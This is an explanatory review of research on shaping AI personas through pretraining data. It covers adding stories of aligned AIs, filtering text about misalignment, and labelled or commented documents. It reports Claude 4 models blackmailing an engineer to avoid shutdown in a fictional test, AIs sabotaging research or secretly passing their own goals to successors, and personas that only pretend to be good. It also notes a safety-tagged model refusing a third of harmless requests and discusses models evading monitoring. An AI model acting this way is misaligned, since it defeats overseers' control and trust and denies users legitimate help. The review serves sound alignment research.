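*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training text about AI. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data (midtraining). One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers deleted documents that contained terms such as "Skynet", or that mentioned an AI or robot along with a word like "manipulates". This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including many harmless documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

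The researchers then posed 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. Most of the questions came from articles, and for each of these questions the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

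| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Text about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Text about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding them also helped on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't only memorized answers to situations it had read about. But these questions were still fairly close to the added documents, because the textbooks cover the same kinds of risk, such as deception and power-seeking.

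All four models went through the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on preferred answers. The advantage from adding good examples shrank from 36 points to 22, and the advantage from removing text about AI shrank from 14 points to 4. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, these advantages were 24 and 6 points.

The documents about misaligned AIs made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, as expected, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Each condition had only one training run, so the reversal could also be due to chance. When they added such documents only near the end of base-model training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 45% to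 46% of the time, compared with 35% after ordinary text. Documents about good behaviour therefore improved the final assistant, while those about misaligned AIs made it worse only when added late.

Models trained with the good examples lost some ability. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added the examples throughout, and to 47% when they added them late. Scores on one test of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. But the model with bad examples throughout also averaged only 46%, so much of the loss may come from adding synthetic text of any kind.

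A more serious limit appeared when the team fine-tuned all four post-trained models on reckless medical, financial or sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix gave consistent protection. The good examples had changed the assistant's default behavior, but fine-tuning could still bring out a harmful persona.

The effect of an optimizer would depend on how strongly the reward favoured the misaligned choice. A drop from 45% to 9% cuts the odds of that choice about eightfold. In the ideal KL-penalized solution with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.21 for the misaligned choice would reverse that cut. After post-training, the good examples had cut the odds only about 3.5-fold, which an advantage of 0.13 would reverse. The models are public, so someone could check these figures by training the models against a flawed reward.

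### Stories and constitutions at Anthropic

Anthropic has used the same approach on much more capable models. In a fictional test, models from its Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to the prior. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats, so it didn't cover a model acting as an agent with access to email. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved in the way its prior made likely for an AI in such a story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

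To change this expectation, they continued training a base model on machine-written documents and then trained it on ordinary chats. The documents included discussions of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and stories about AIs that live up to it. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but a large, well-made mixture of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

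The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but the rewards in that experiment favoured harmless behaviour. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a better prior holds up when the reward favours a harmful persona. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

Stories had worked poorly for Tice and colleagues, whose fiction included classic novels rewritten to add a kind AI companion. They suggest that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply lessons from everyday settings to high-stakes ones. Anthropic's stories also explained why the character acted well, often by narrating its thoughts. Neither group tested which of these differences mattered.

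Changing the prior may not be the easiest remedy either. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Average misconduct on three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. This was ordinary post-training and required no change to the pretraining text. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from the document experiments, which used a different baseline.

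### Labelled text and a marked voice

Labelling pretraining documents could make a persona rarer without deleting anything. Suppose 1% of documents are deceptive, and a classifier labels 90% of those as bad, along with 5% of the honest ones. About 0.1% of the documents labelled good are then deceptive. If a model has learned what the labels mean and always writes under the good label, it gets the same tenfold reduction in deception as it would if developers had deleted everything labelled bad, but it has also learned what deception looks like.

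The weakness is that harmful text makes up a larger share of the documents labelled bad than of the corpus as a whole. In this example, about 15% of the documents labelled bad are deceptive. Anyone who can put the bad label in a prompt therefore starts with a much more harmful prior, and so does an optimizer that learns to write the label.

In 2023, Korbak and others proposed a version of this that conditions pretraining on human preferences. SafeLM, which Maini and others released in 2025, combines tags on harmful text with filtering, rewritten documents and examples of refusals. When Minder and colleagues tested SafeLM, it was better than their own small models at resisting attempts to get harmful answers, but it also refused 33% of harmless requests. After they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused only 17% of harmless requests but became less resistant to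 attacks. Because SafeLM combines so many measures, we can't tell from these results how much the tags contribute.

Minder and colleagues combined labels with added text in a different way. They inserted a short comment into about 10% of documents rather than labeling them as a whole. Each comment followed a special marker and judged the preceding text by a written constitution, in the voice of the assistant they wanted. For example, the assistant might interrupt a scam email to explain why deceiving people is wrong. They commented on every document that the classifier rated harmful and on an equal amount of harmless text. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text.

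Post-training then used the same marker and answer style, so that the model would link the chat assistant to the voice it had learned in pretraining. In models with 3 billion parameters, adding the comments from the start of pretraining reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the improvement was only about 2 points. This suggests the benefit grows with scale, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

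Other results support the claim that the assistant took on the persona from pretraining. After the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model that had seen comments throughout pretraining still cited the article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited it. Third-person comments did little to improve how well small models followed the constitution. The reduction in risky choices also depended on post-training in the matching style. Anthropic's models showed a similar gap between the beliefs they reported as Claude's and those they reported as their own.

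Minder and colleagues got different results from Tice and colleagues when they added text late in training. In Tice's experiments, good examples added only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well after post-training as examples added throughout (15% misaligned choices compared with 13%). In Minder's experiments, comments added only during midtraining made models harder to attack but did not reduce risky choices in the dilemmas, possibly because the comments never targeted those dilemmas, whereas Tice's documents described situations like those in the test. Late training may be enough to teach a model to handle situations that developers anticipate. Anthropic's documents also came late and helped with situations they didn't describe, but its models were far more capable.

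The change in values lasted better than the resistance to attack. After further training on chemistry lessons, all the models made more risky choices, but those trained with comments from the start still made fewer than the others. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20% to 60% of the time after it, depending on the model. Mixing 5% safety examples into the chemistry lessons prevented most of the damage.

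### Is a character harder to remove than a fact?

Filtering has had its clearest successes with dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and useful abilities were unaffected. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering lowered scores on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons nearly to chance, with no notable loss of unrelated knowledge. The filtered models also resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the removed knowledge.

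The filter can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this can work even with unreliable labels, given enough computing power for pretraining.

Characters are probably much harder to remove. A model can't easily guess a laboratory procedure it has never read, but it can come up with a treacherous AI character by combining what it has read about treacherous people and ordinary AIs. Tice's filter removed most text about AI and nearly all negative portrayals of it, but the base model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time. EleutherAI's models resisted heavy fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad advice made all of Tice's models misaligned.

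Filters that check documents one at a time can also miss a harmful persona spread across many documents. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, points out that a model can infer a whole character from examples that are harmless individually. For example, almost any filter would have let through the 90 facts about Hitler.

### Should developers remove discussion of AI misalignment?

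Writing about AI safety describes AIs that deceive people and seize power unusually often. The persona argument for removing it from the pretraining text is that a model learns in post-training that it is an AI, so it may imitate these characters. The 14-point improvement in Tice's filtered base model supports this argument.

Another argument for removing text is about secrecy and doesn't depend on personas. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes removing documents about how models work internally and how researchers detect misaligned ones. A model that has never read about a monitoring technique should find it harder to evade. The essay predicts large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability. Tice and colleagues otherwise favour adding text over removing it, but they agree that it may be worthwhile to filter out details of how developers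 monitor a model's reasoning.

*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI clever enough to be dangerous can work out that resources are useful and that it can't finish a task after being shut down. It adds that no serious plan can require that nobody on the internet calls AI unsafe. This is a good argument against trying to keep such ideas from a very capable system. It is weaker against the persona argument, because knowing that power is useful doesn't determine whether the assistant will seek it. In Tice's experiments, text about good AIs greatly reduced misaligned choices, even though many of those documents described the misaligned option and why the AI rejected it.

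Another objection is that a model needs to understand deceit to recognize and avoid it. Minder and colleagues found some support for this in their smaller models. When they kept the assistant's comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents, it followed the constitution hardly better than an ordinary model. In Tice's experiments, models trained with both the filter and good examples made misaligned choices 16% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% for good examples alone, so the filter added nothing there. A model that knows little about misalignment would also be less useful to researchers trying to prevent it.

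Nardo argues that a character's opposite takes little extra information to describe. If so, adding detailed good examples of a kind AI might also make a cruel one easier to specify. Tice's results count against this for ordinary questions, where good examples made misaligned choices much rarer. But the model with good examples was no harder to corrupt through fine-tuning, so the risk remains possible when someone deliberately tries to bring out the opposite.

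Some sceptics think the dispute matters little because discussion of misalignment might change the odds between a good and a bad persona by only a couple of bits, or about fourfold, and post-training then changes them far more. A difference of about that size, 3.5-fold, survived post-training in Tice's experiments. But that post-training included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily.

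Filtering could also make misconduct harder to notice. When current models misbehave, they often act like cartoon villains, perhaps because they were trained on stories in which bad AIs behave that way. A model trained without those stories might misbehave more subtly, though none of these experiments tested this.

The hardest case is an AI persona that only pretends to be good. Adding records of kind actions wouldn't make this persona rarer relative to a sincere one, because the records fit both equally well. Stories that narrate a character's private thoughts might do better, since a pretender would have different thoughts. That would be a reason to prefer Anthropic's kind of story to examples that show only good conduct. But even many such stories couldn't exclude the kind of rule Cohen and colleagues describe, which matches good conduct until something happens that no text has recorded.
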